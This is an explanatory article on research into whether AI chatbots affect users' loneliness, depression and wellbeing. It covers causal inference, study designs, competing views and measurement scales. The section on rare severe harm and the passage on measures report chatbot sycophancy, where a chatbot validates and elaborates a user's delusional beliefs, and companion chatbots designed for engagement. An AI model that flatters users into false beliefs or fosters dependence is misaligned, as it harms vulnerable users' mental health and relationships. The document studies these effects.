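# Measuring whether AI chatbots change their users' mental health over time

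## What it means to say that a chatbot changed someone's mental health

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, statistical systems that companies train on large amounts of text and then tune to give helpful replies. OpenAI released the first mass-market chatbot of this kind, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Since then, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how regular use affects people's loneliness, mood and mental health, and they have reached conflicting answers. Some of the conflict is about facts, but much of it arises because researchers have asked different questions and reported all the answers as "the effect of AI chatbots".

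Chatbots are built for different purposes. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is designed for a wide range of tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. A treatment chatbot is meant to prevent or reduce psychological distress. One person may use all of these, and may treat an assistant as a companion, so the type of product only roughly indicates how someone uses it.

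### Who uses chatbots, and for what

More than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). By November the figure was 1.2 billion, according to an OpenAI product lead quoted in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). These counts are probably somewhat higher than the true number of people, because one person can have two accounts. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, including about a quarter who used them daily and 4% who said they used them almost constantly.

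Most of this use is instrumental, meaning that people want to get something done rather than find company or comfort. The best evidence comes from the messages themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort one message from each of roughly 1.1 million conversations. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and information-seeking and writing about 24% each. Over the whole sample, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%.

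Those small percentages may undercount personal messages. The sample left out users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and deleted conversations, and it seems likely that people delete or withhold their most intimate chats more often than others. The classification also puts "health, fitness, beauty, or self-care" under practical guidance, so a message about panic attacks might not be counted as personal. ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so if the 1.9% share held across all of them, around 340 million a week would be personal.

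Only a small share of chatbot conversations are social, but many people have them occasionally. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that in the same February 2026 survey, 42% of US adults said they used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 active ChatGPT users and classed only 3.2% of their conversations as about relationships or personal reflection. Yet just a fifth of those users said they had never used AI for social purposes.

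Estimates of how many people use companion chatbots for companionship depend heavily on how the researcher asks. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Estimates also depend on definitions. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, counts coaching and interpersonal advice as "affective" use alongside companionship and romantic role-play, a much wider category than companionship alone. The mix of uses also changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracks the roles that users give the assistant and finds that the companion role, though less common than assistant or adviser, grew gradually over the period.

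An average over all chatbot users mostly reflects people asking for recipes, edits and explanations. If chatbots affect mental health mainly through intimate conversation, that average will dilute the effect. But they might instead affect it by replacing small everyday exchanges with other people, in which case researchers would need to study these practical requests.

### One person, two outcomes

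Suppose that in January a woman starts talking to a chatbot every evening, and in June she scores 12 on a depression questionnaire where higher is worse. The causal effect of the chatbot on her is $Y^1 - Y^0$, where $Y^1$ is her June score with the chatbot and $Y^0$ is the June score she would have had if she had spent those evenings in some other specified way. If $Y^0$ is 15, the chatbot helped her by three points, and if it is 9, the chatbot harmed her by three. Nobody knows $Y^0$, and everything that was observed is consistent with either value.

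This definition of an effect goes back at least to David Hume, and *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* dates its general adoption in epidemiology to the 1980s. Under this definition, her January score cannot stand in for $Y^0$, because people often start using a new source of comfort at a low point, and many low points pass by themselves. Her own opinion is evidence, but when she says that the chatbot rescued or ruined her, she is guessing how she would have fared without it.

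No one can observe the same person both using and not using a chatbot over the same period, so researchers usually estimate an average effect by comparing groups. That average can hide large differences between people. If a chatbot improves 100 people's scores by one point each and worsens ten people's by ten points each, the average effect among those 110 people is zero.

### Why "the effect of chatbots" has no single value

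*Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* argues that it is meaningless to speak of "the effect of smoking a pack a day" without at least implying an alternative. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs.

The answer also depends on the comparator, the alternative against which researchers judge chatbot use. An hour with a chatbot might leave a lonely man better off than an hour staring at the wall but worse off than an hour on the phone to his brother. A researcher could correctly report a benefit using the first comparator or harm using the second. Many trials have no comparator that would show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, which is the question most people care about. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) finds relatively little research that estimates the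 effect of chatbot use on mental health at all. It cites a randomized trial that compared ways of interacting, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without a chatbot. A company could use such a trial to choose which version to release.

Even a comparator that sounds like "no AI" needs to be read closely. Zhao and colleagues compared people asked to give up AI assistants for fourteen days with people asked to give them up for one day.

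How much and how long someone uses a chatbot also matters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A four-week trial with new users therefore measures lighter and less varied use than many of them would later develop.

The meaning of the claim also depends on what the researchers varied. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of deploying one conversational system instead of another, the effect of a feature of the conversation, and the effect of the total amount of that feature a person encounters. In its example, researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot set to be civil or uncivil about politics. An irritable user may provoke more rudeness from the same chatbot than a calm user does,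 so the amount of rudeness isn't random even when the setting is. The same problem applies to studies of companionship, where randomly assigning people a warm chatbot measures the effect of that chatbot better than it measures the effect of an extra hour of warmth.

Finally, a measured effect applies to the kind of people studied. Zhao and colleagues included only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Their result doesn't cover people who would refuse that offer, perhaps because a chatbot is their main confidant. A claim about what chatbots do is incomplete without the product, the kind of use, the amount, the duration, the comparator and the people.

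### A town where chatbots do nothing

Imagine a town of 1,000 people where chatbots have no effect on depression. Of these people, 200 are lonely and 800 are not. Lonely people like having something to talk to, so 60% of them use chatbots, compared with 20% of the others. Loneliness also makes depression more likely, so 40% of the lonely people are depressed, compared with 10% of the others. Within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to be depressed.

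| | Users | Depressed users | Non-users | Depressed non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 120 | 48 | 80 | 32 |
| Not lonely | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| Everyone | 280 | 64 (22.9%) | 720 | 96 (13.3%) |

A surveyor who asks only about chatbot use and depression will find that 22.9% of users and 13.3% of non-users are depressed. The surveyor could correctly report that users are about 70% more likely to be depressed, but taking their chatbots away would not cure any of them.

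People who choose to use chatbots already differ from those who do not, which can create a misleading association between chatbot use and mental health. This is called confounding by selection. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of US adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and over. One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, a higher share than among older adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Anything that makes younger adults more or less distressed than older adults will therefore affect a raw comparison of users with non-users. Selection can also conceal harm. Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in well-paid professions are more likely to use ChatGPT for work. If these people have better mental health to begin with, the comparison will make chatbots look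 better for mental health than they are.

In the imaginary town, the surveyor can remove the false effect by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, and other users with other non-users. Depression rates are then the same for users and non-users, at 40% among the lonely and 10% among the rest. This works because loneliness is the only thing that matters there and the surveyor can measure it perfectly. If the questionnaire instead missed half of the lonely people at random, the group labeled "not lonely" would contain 100 lonely people, and within that group 18.2% of users would be depressed, compared with 11.8% of non-users. The surveyor would report an effect that does not exist, even after adjusting for loneliness.

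Another possible error is reverse causation, in which distress leads to chatbot use but the data look as if use led to distress. For example, a depressed man who cannot sleep might open a chatbot at three in the morning, and a survey the following week would record a depressed chatbot user. Measuring the same people repeatedly helps because researchers can check which came first, but something else may have caused both. A divorce in March might lead someone to start using a chatbot in April and to become depressed by June. If the study did not record the divorce, its data would show only chatbot use followed by depression.

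The town's figures could also mean that chatbots caused the loneliness. People may have taken up chatbots, seen less of their friends and become lonely as a result. This would be social displacement, the loss of contact with other people because a chatbot takes the time or the role they would have had. Loneliness would then be a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. The table could look exactly the same, but the gap between 22.9% and 13.3% would be real harm, and the surveyor would have hidden it by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users. Researchers should hold a confounder constant, but not a mediator if they want to measure the whole effect. They can't work out which of the two loneliness is from a one-off survey, because that depends on whether people became lonely before or after they started using chatbots.

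### What a coin toss fixes, and what can still go wrong

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 townspeople to decide who uses a chatbot, and everyone complies. Each group of 500 then includes about 100 lonely people. About 80 people in each group (16%) are depressed, so the false effect disappears. The coin toss balances loneliness without anyone having to measure it. On average, it balances everything else about people's pasts too, including traits no researcher has thought of. It also rules out reverse causation, because a person's mood can't affect how the coin lands.

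*Turtles all the way down* describes the ideal experiment as randomized and blinded, with full compliance and no dropouts. Under those conditions, association equals causation. Chatbot trials don't meet most of these conditions. Participants generally know whether they have a chatbot, so their hopes and expectations can affect their answers. Some people told to give up AI use it anyway. Researchers handle this with an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the instructions they received, whether or not they followed them. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when researchers try to estimate any other effect, a trial with dropouts or imperfect adherence has the same problems as a study without random assignment.

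Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, can distort results the most. In the earlier example, two groups of 500 each had 80 depressed members. If half of the depressed people in the chatbot group quit because they find the daily chats a burden, 460 people remain, of whom 40, or 8.7%, are depressed. The other group is still at 16%, so the chatbot appears to have nearly halved depression even if it had no effect. Who leaves matters more than how many, and researchers can rarely be sure which kinds of people left, but unequal dropout is at least a warning. Zhao and colleagues chose a one-day control group partly to prevent unequal dropout, yet 85.9% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI completed the final survey, against 74.3% of the control group. This may be partly because the longer abstainers could earn $80 for complying and the others $5.71.

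Assigning people by coin flip balances the groups only roughly, so chance can still affect the result. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of values for the effect that are reasonably compatible with the data. If they repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With 500 people in each group and depression at 16% in both, the interval for the difference runs from about 4.5 percentage points better to 4.5 points worse. A paper would report "no significant effect", which readers might mistake for proof that chatbots are harmless. But the interval includes a harm of three points, which would mean 30 million more people with depression among a billion users. With 50 people in each group, the interval would extend about 14 points either way and rule out very little.

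A confidence interval accounts only for random error. If we surveyed a million people in a larger copy of the imaginary town, we would estimate the gap between users and non-users at 9.5 points, give or take 0.2, even though the chatbot's true effect there is zero.

Researchers cannot always assign people at random to use a chatbot. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) calls random assignment "neither practical nor ethical" for companion chatbots. It instead matches people who started using them with similar people who did not, based on the words in their earlier social media posts and how often those posts expressed depression, anxiety or loneliness. This is a quasi-experiment, a study that imitates random assignment. The matching cannot account for feelings that people did not post about, so the two groups may still have differed in those.

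The main designs compare as follows.

| Design | What it holds constant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Only the traits that researchers measure and adjust for | Whether use or distress came first; every unmeasured difference between users and non-users |
| Cohort: researchers measure the same people repeatedly and assign them to nothing | Each person's earlier state and, in some analyses, their lasting traits | Events between measurements that change both use and mood |
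| Quasi-experiment: researchers match similar people, or use an outside event that changed who was exposed | The traits used for matching, or whatever the event left unchanged | Differences that the matching missed; anything else that changed at the same time |
| Trial that assigns people to use a chatbot | All earlier differences between the groups, on average | Attrition; whether weeks of assigned use resemble years of chosen use |
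| Deactivation trial: existing users give up the technology for a time | All earlier differences between the groups, on average | Attrition; past effects that a few weeks off cannot undo; people who would refuse to stop |
| Conversation logs | Nothing about the user, though the record of what people typed is exact | How people fared offline, and how they would have fared otherwise |
| Case report | Nothing, though the history of one person can be very detailed | What would have happened without the chatbot; how common such cases are |

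## Four views of what chatbots do to their users

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describe how chatbots come to feel like companions. Language models become more fluent and respond better to emotion, and companies give them names, voices, memories and personalities. Some users then confide in them, rely on them and treat them as friends. Some of these users feel supported and less lonely, while others become dependent or lose touch with other people.

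Researchers disagree about that last step, including which outcome is common, who experiences it, and whether the chatbot caused it. Their answers fall roughly into four views, and few researchers hold only one. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, has published findings that support at least three.

### Chatbots crowd out people

Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips. She says people starved of company may as well eat them, but shouldn't let them replace better food (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). Stanford's Yutong Zhang, who studied Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions*, calls AI companionship a "social snack" (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026).

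The snack comparison contains a causal claim. Loneliness works a little like hunger, in that it is unpleasant and pushes people to look for company. An evening chat with a chatbot eases the loneliness, so the user doesn't phone a friend. One missed call does almost no harm, but friendships need effort from both people, and after enough missed calls the friend stops phoning too. The user is now lonelier than before, and the chatbot is still the easiest remedy. Zhang and her colleague Dora Zhao worry about this vicious circle mainly for people who already have few friends.

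The argument also requires that the chatbot dull the need without meeting it. Zhang and Dora Zhao point out that a chatbot has no personal life to share in return, and that companies design companion chatbots to keep people engaged. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, argues that people build trust and rapport face to face, where they risk saying something the other person won't like. That risk is much smaller with an agreeable chatbot.

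A chatbot might also change what people expect of each other. One contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* argues that a program with no body and nothing at stake can offer only "pretend empathy", which patients may come to accept as enough. Someone who gets used to a listener with no needs could find friends tiresome without spending any less time with them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes several hypotheses for researchers to test, which link traits of companion chatbots to poorer human relationships or reduced autonomy.

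Practical use of chatbots could also replace contact with other people. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a lecture has one less reason to message a classmate, a message that might have led them to talk about other things.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that chatbots replace phone calls to other people. If they mostly replace television or scrolling, they don't take time away from anyone. In her own research, Pfeifer used audio recordings of daily life and found that people spoke fewer words a day with each year from 2005 to 2019. She suspects that technology drove much of the decline, and the recordings make it plausible that technology can displace conversation. But they end three years before ChatGPT appeared. People were already talking less when chatbots arrived, so an hour with a chatbot may often replace an hour with some other screen.

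The view would be less plausible if people who took up chatbots kept seeing their friends as often as before, if people who gave up chatbots filled the time with other solitary activities, or if contact with friends usually dropped before the chatbot use began.

### Chatbots reach people who have nobody else

Suppose a widower in a small town is drinking too much and is ashamed of it. The nearest therapist has a long waiting list, and he doesn't want his children to know. A chatbot is available when he wants to talk, and he doesn't expect it to think less of him, so he admits the problem for the first time. Putting it into words and getting a calm reply make him feel better that night. The reply may also suggest a next step, such as what to say to his doctor, and having admitted the problem to the chatbot makes it easier to admit again.

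The disclosure step has some support. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication that includes the complaint about pretend empathy also includes an opposing argument, which notes that people often disclose more to AI than to humans and that some report feeling more empathy from AI than from physicians online. The argument is that researchers should judge chatbots by whether people benefit, rather than by how closely they resemble human therapy. By that standard, whether the program felt anything would hardly matter if the widower drank less and stayed well.

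People who worry about chatbots often accept part of this view. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, testified to the US Senate for the American Psychological Association about potentially severe harms, but he also said that AI could expand access to mental health treatment (Prinstein, 2025). The best evidence of benefit, however, comes from a narrower setting than the widower's. Li and colleagues found that the evidence was strongest for treatment chatbots reducing symptoms over short periods, while evidence that companion chatbots produce lasting reductions in loneliness was still emerging.

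Using a chatbot could also help people talk to each other. Dunn and colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated. This is the opposite of displacement, though the experiment didn't compare rehearsing with a chatbot to rehearsing with a friend or a notepad.

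The claim about reach is easier to check than the claim about benefit. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large survey of secondary school students in England. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for mental health support were also getting help from friends, family or professionals. But most of them still wanted more support, so chatbots may have been filling a gap left by the other help. The survey covered only students, who see other people at school, and the results may be different for adults who live alone.

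Even for people with no one else to talk to, feeling better after a chat isn't enough. Dunn calls such momentary benefits easy to test but warns that they don't establish a long-term benefit. This view would be wrong if isolated people felt better after each conversation but were no better off six months later than similar people who hadn't used a chatbot.

### Distressed people seek out chatbots

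Few researchers defend the third view outright. It appears mostly as a caveat, when researchers warn that their own result is a correlation. It still deserves serious consideration because it can explain both apparent harm and apparent benefit with the same facts.

A woman might become lonely after moving to a new city, start talking to a chatbot, and make friends by spring. An early survey of people like her would make chatbots appear to cause loneliness, and a follow-up in spring would make them appear to cure it, when the real causes were the move and the new friends.

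Dunn and Dunnigan Folk found that people turned to AI for companionship more as they became lonelier, which supports the first step in this story. Zhang and Dora Zhao consider it striking that Character.AI users who were more willing to share sensitive information had lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. Selection offers another possible explanation. The sensitive topics included emotional distress, substance use and suicidal thoughts, and people with those problems have more to confide and would probably report lower well-being whether or not they had a chatbot.

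A separate part of this view is that the average effect of chatbots is close to zero. This is plausible because most use is for practical tasks, and because many people who want comfort would otherwise find something similar. In another trial by Dunn and colleagues, students who talked to a supportive chatbot were no less lonely afterward than students who wrote in a journal. But if journaling reduces loneliness, the chatbot may have reduced it by about as much, so the result suggests an effect near zero only if journaling has no effect.

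Evidence for selection therefore doesn't rule out an effect. Lonely people could be more likely to use chatbots and also become lonelier because of them. Selection would then explain only part of the gap in loneliness between users and non-users.

A trial that assigned people to use chatbots would count against the view if chatbot use clearly raised or lowered their average loneliness. Repeated surveys would also count against it if a person's loneliness rose after their chatbot use did, and no outside event explained both. Folk and Dunn report a pattern like this over a year, though Dunn says only that turning to AI can "potentially" make loneliness worse.

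### Most users are unaffected and a few are badly harmed

Companies tune chatbots using people's ratings of their replies, which Li and colleagues note can make the chatbots overly agreeable. This leads to sycophancy, the tendency to reinforce what a user believes or wants even when it is harmful. For example, a man who begins to suspect that his neighbors are sending him coded signals might ask a chatbot about it. The chatbot treats the signals as a serious possibility and suggests what they might mean. The man returns with new "evidence" that builds on those suggestions. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, in which both sides have by now taken the signals for granted. There is no friend in the conversation who might look alarmed and call his sister.

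Psychiatrists Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and John Torous of Harvard Medical School are concerned about chatbots that validate delusional beliefs and elaborate on them. The announcement of their webinar, JMIR Publications' *The AI Echo Chamber* (2026), describes this process. It requires a false belief to start from, or at least a person prone to one, which would explain why millions of people can ask the same chatbot about recipes without coming to harm. This also suggests protecting vulnerable users as a remedy, and the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) reports that psychologists are pushing for safeguards to do so.

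Researchers mean different things by "vulnerable", though. In the Stanford study, heavy use was associated with low well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, most strongly when they came for companionship. Heavy users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful scored well. The relationship therefore differed between groups, as this view would suggest, but the group with few confidants is not tiny, and low well-being is less severe than psychosis. Moderate harm to a large minority is a separate claim from catastrophic harm to a very small one, and an ordinary survey or trial might detect the first but would probably miss the second.

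The severe version would be much weaker if breakdowns were no more common among chatbot users than among equally vulnerable people who did not use chatbots. Chatbots have more than a billion users, so many people will have a psychotic episode while using one by coincidence. The view also becomes impossible to refute if "vulnerable" just means whoever turned out to be harmed. Researchers therefore need to say in advance who is vulnerable, and compare those people with similar people who went without a chatbot or used a more cautious one. Severely lonely people are an obvious group to start with, but Dunn says nobody knows whether chatbots help even them.

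### A coalition that combines two views

Some of the most organized concern about chatbots draws on both displacement and severe harm. In February 2026, Zak Stein founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced that it was supporting the coalition along with Prinstein and his university, the Human Change Foundation, and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that previously worked on the harms of social media. The group, now called the AI Psychological Research Coalition, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on October 19 and 20, 2026, and announced the results in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026).

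The blog post SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) summarizes that announcement. By its account, participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
- emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- epistemology and information
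- human development, especially in children and adolescents

They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they would keep up to date.

Deaths and crises belong to the fourth view, while attachment and relationships belong largely to the first. The list does not include benefits as a separate area, although the Center for Humane Technology accepts that AI can reduce symptoms of depression. The Center argues for urgency on the grounds that conclusive evidence about social media came too late to protect a generation. This argument concerns how long to wait for evidence, so someone who thinks the average effect is zero could accept it without changing their mind.

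One of the coalition's methods is to invite adults to submit their stories if they or someone they know changed significantly in behavior, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. The stories could reveal kinds of harm that no questionnaire covers, but they can't show how often those harms occur, because people who noticed no change have no reason to write in. Prinstein has also called for independent research that follows people over time, as a senator noted in written questions that Prinstein answered in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots: Questions for the Record* (2025).

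### How all four could be partly right

Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot and we know its causal effect on each person's loneliness score. It makes no difference for 900. Another 60 had nobody to talk to, and the chatbot improves their scores by two points each. Thirty more stop seeing friends, and their scores worsen by two points each. The last 10 become obsessed, and their scores worsen by six points each. The gains and losses each total 120 points, so the average effect is zero. If these 1,000 people were lonelier than non-users before they started, selection would account for the whole average gap between the two groups.

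In this example, displacement, help, selection and rare severe harm all occur. A researcher who interviewed only the 60 or only the 10 would understand those people accurately but get a misleading picture of chatbots in general.

The strong versions of the views conflict. Chatbots can't make the average user both lonelier and less lonely over the same period, compared with the same alternative, and they do neither if the average effect is zero. But many apparent conflicts disappear once researchers specify the time span and what they are comparing chatbot use with. For example, a chatbot can comfort someone tonight but leave them more isolated next year. The third and fourth views fit together most easily, because we would expect an average effect near zero if most users are unaffected and severe harm is rare.

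### Where the views part

The views lead to different predictions on five points.

| Point | Chatbots displace people | Chatbots help | Mostly selection | Rare, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of cause | Use reduces contact, which increases loneliness, which leads to more use | Distress leads to use, then eases faster than it otherwise would | Distress leads to use, and use changes little afterward | No effect on most people; in vulnerable people, symptoms and use reinforce each other |
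| Comparator | Worse than the human contact it replaces | Better than having no support | About the same as whatever else the person would have done | For vulnerable people, worse than no chatbot or a more cautious one |
| Choice of outcome | Time with friends and closeness to them fall, even if mood improves at first | Distress and loneliness fall | No measure moves much | Delusions and self-harm increase, while average questionnaire scores barely move |
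| Time span | Comfort today, harm over months or years | Quick relief that lasts or builds up | No effect over any period, though many people recover by themselves | No change for most people, but serious decline in a few |
| Average or rare harm | The average user ends up worse off | The average user ends up better off, and isolated people gain most | The average effect is near zero and differs little between people | The average effect is near zero, but a few people suffer very large harms |

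All four views are compatible with distressed people turning to chatbots, so showing that loneliness comes before use does little to settle the dispute. The views differ on what happens after use increases.

The same result can seem to support several views, depending on what the chatbot is compared with. In Dunn's trial with students, loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and it fell no more among chatbot users than among those who kept a journal. Someone worried about displacement can point to the greater benefit of talking to a person, while a skeptic can point to the chatbot's lack of advantage over a journal. Someone who thinks chatbots help can reply that an isolated person has no fellow student to talk to and may not keep a journal either.

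The choice of outcome matters because a fall in loneliness could be good or bad. If the snack comparison is right, people don't phone a friend because chatting with the bot has made them feel less lonely. A short trial that finds reduced loneliness fits both the first view and the second, unless the researchers also measure time spent with other people. Chatbot use may also affect different aspects of loneliness differently. Folk and Dunn found that it predicted later feelings of emotional isolation, but did not predict a significant drop in people's more stable sense of social connection.

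Longer studies would help, but they are difficult to do well. The Center for Humane Technology argues that clinicians can't study how AI affects people over weeks and months because they lack long-term records of conversations. Li and colleagues note that companies' ongoing updates to models, memory and safety rules also make studies hard to repeat, and a person who uses one chatbot for a year may in practice have used several different versions.

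Finally, even a good estimate of the average effect may not test the fourth view. If a chatbot caused a breakdown in one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would most likely include no such cases, but there would be 100,000 among a billion users.

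## What the studies measure, and how far the measures can be trusted

Researchers nearly always measure loneliness, distress or dependence with questionnaires, in which people rate a list of statements and the researchers add up or average the ratings. The questionnaires on loneliness and depression are older than today's chatbots, and many other studies have tested them. Those on dependence are newer, and researchers have mostly adapted them from work on other habits.

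### The main scales

| Scale | Sample item | Range | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 questions | "I feel left out" | 8 to 32, or 1 to 4 as an average | More loneliness |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | 0 to 27 | More symptoms |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | "Not being able to stop or control worrying" | 0 to 21 | More symptoms |
| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0 to 25, usually rescaled to 0 to 100 | Better wellbeing |
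| Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 questions | How many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month | 0 to 30, or 0 to 5 as an average | A larger network |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | "My life is going well" | 54 statements rated 1 to 5, in 18 subscales | Depends on the subscale |
| Separation distress, 1 question | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | 0 to 100 | More attachment |
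| Problematic Generative AI Use Scale, 6 questions | "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" | 1 to 5 | More problematic use |

The UCLA scale leaves out the word "lonely" to reduce biased answers, according to *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms among retirees*. Some people who would admit to lacking companionship would not call themselves lonely, so asking directly about loneliness can give a different result. Scores on the short version closely match those on the original 20 questions. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)* cites a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

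On the PHQ-9, people rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* gives cut-offs of 5, 10, 15 and 20 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. Chatbot trials often use a shorter version with two questions on depression and two on anxiety.

### Why the measures can disagree

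Loneliness is roughly the gap between the company people have and the company they want, so a chatbot that makes people want less company could reduce both their loneliness and their time with friends. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and both loneliness and socializing fell slightly. Every participant used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes, but the result shows that the two measures can fall together.

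Mood after a chat differs from the other measures because it can change within minutes, and the change can fade the same day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 UK adults to chatbots with different levels of relationship-seeking behavior. People whose chatbots showed more of this behavior were in a slightly better mood after each chat, but a month later their emotional health was no better than that of the others.

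A depression score combines several symptoms that a chatbot could affect differently. Talking to one until two in the morning might ease a man's low mood but worsen his sleep, and his PHQ-9 total could stay the same. Life satisfaction is a judgment about everything from health to marriage, so a month of pleasant conversations might not affect it.

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues checked how closely such measures go together by analyzing answers to 23 questions from the scales on loneliness, social networks, depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The answers formed two clusters, which they called emotional health and social health. The correlation between the clusters was 0.39, so one accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. The correlation describes differences between people at one moment, but it is still a reason not to assume that improving one would improve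 the other.

Loneliness questionnaires may also miss harm that develops slowly. Ruan and colleagues argue that someone who socializes less might not feel lonely at first but could get worse at connecting with people over the years. They describe a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people assigned to a more sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their in-person interactions, a difference that a study measuring only loneliness could have missed.

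### Short questionnaires and stable scores

Every answer contains some noise. A woman might tick "sometimes" on Monday and "rarely" on Tuesday without becoming any less lonely. Averaging several questions cancels out some of the noise. Psychologists call the share of variation in scores that isn't noise the reliability of a scale. If its questions have an average correlation of $r$ with each other, the reliability of $k$ questions together is

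$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The eight-question UCLA loneliness scale had a reliability of 0.84 in its original validation, which implies a reliability of about 0.4 for a single question. Noise spreads out the scores, so an effect measured in standard deviations looks smaller. A true effect of 0.1 SD would appear as about 0.09 SD on the full scale but 0.06 SD on one question, and a trial using one question would need about twice as many people to detect it as one using the full scale.

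A single question can still be better for measuring a narrow feeling, or one that researchers want to ask about often. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with one question and specified it before the trial, so they could not pick whichever question gave the most striking result.

Scores on some scales hardly change during a short study, however many questions the scales have. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who started one point lonelier than others ended about 0.88 points lonelier on average. The UCLA questions cover how often people feel a certain way in general, so one better or worse month may not change someone's answers. Similarly, on the Lubben scale, a man who used to see his brother every week and now sees him once a month would still count him as a relative he sees at least once a month. Folk and Dunn's two measures of loneliness also differed in this respect,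 since one covered a more stable sense of connection.

Stable scores also make effects easier to detect, because adjusting for people's starting scores leaves less unexplained variation. If scores were equally spread out at the start and end, a coefficient of 0.88 would leave only 23% of the variation unexplained, and the trial could reach the same precision with about a quarter as many people as it would need without the adjustment. The trial would therefore be good at detecting any change that people report, but would still miss changes that the questions don't cover. Asking about the past week instead of life in general would help it pick up such changes.

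### Remembered use and recorded use

Surveys often ask people how much they use chatbots, and the answers can be inaccurate. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* covers a study that compared people's estimates with their browsing records and found a moderate correlation. beSpacific's *AI is not popular, and AI users are unpleasant asshats* gives the correlation as 0.329. But the researchers used 90 days of history from Chrome on desktop computers, so they would have missed someone who used ChatGPT only on a phone. Some of the mismatch could come from the records rather than people's memories.

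Random errors in how people remember their use will usually make a real association between use and mental health look weaker than it is. But if people's mood affects how they remember, the survey can show an association that doesn't exist. Suppose everyone uses a chatbot for 30 minutes a day, but depressed people feel guilty about it and report 40. The survey will seem to show that heavier users are more depressed. There is no simple correction, because studies of phones and social media have found overestimates in some groups and underestimates in others.

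People's recall of their chatbot use may be accurate enough for some purposes. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a 2025 master's thesis, concludes that surveys give a workable signal of how much people use ChatGPT, while logs add detail about how they use it. But it compared groups without linking each person's answers to their own log, and group totals can match even when many people's answers are wrong.

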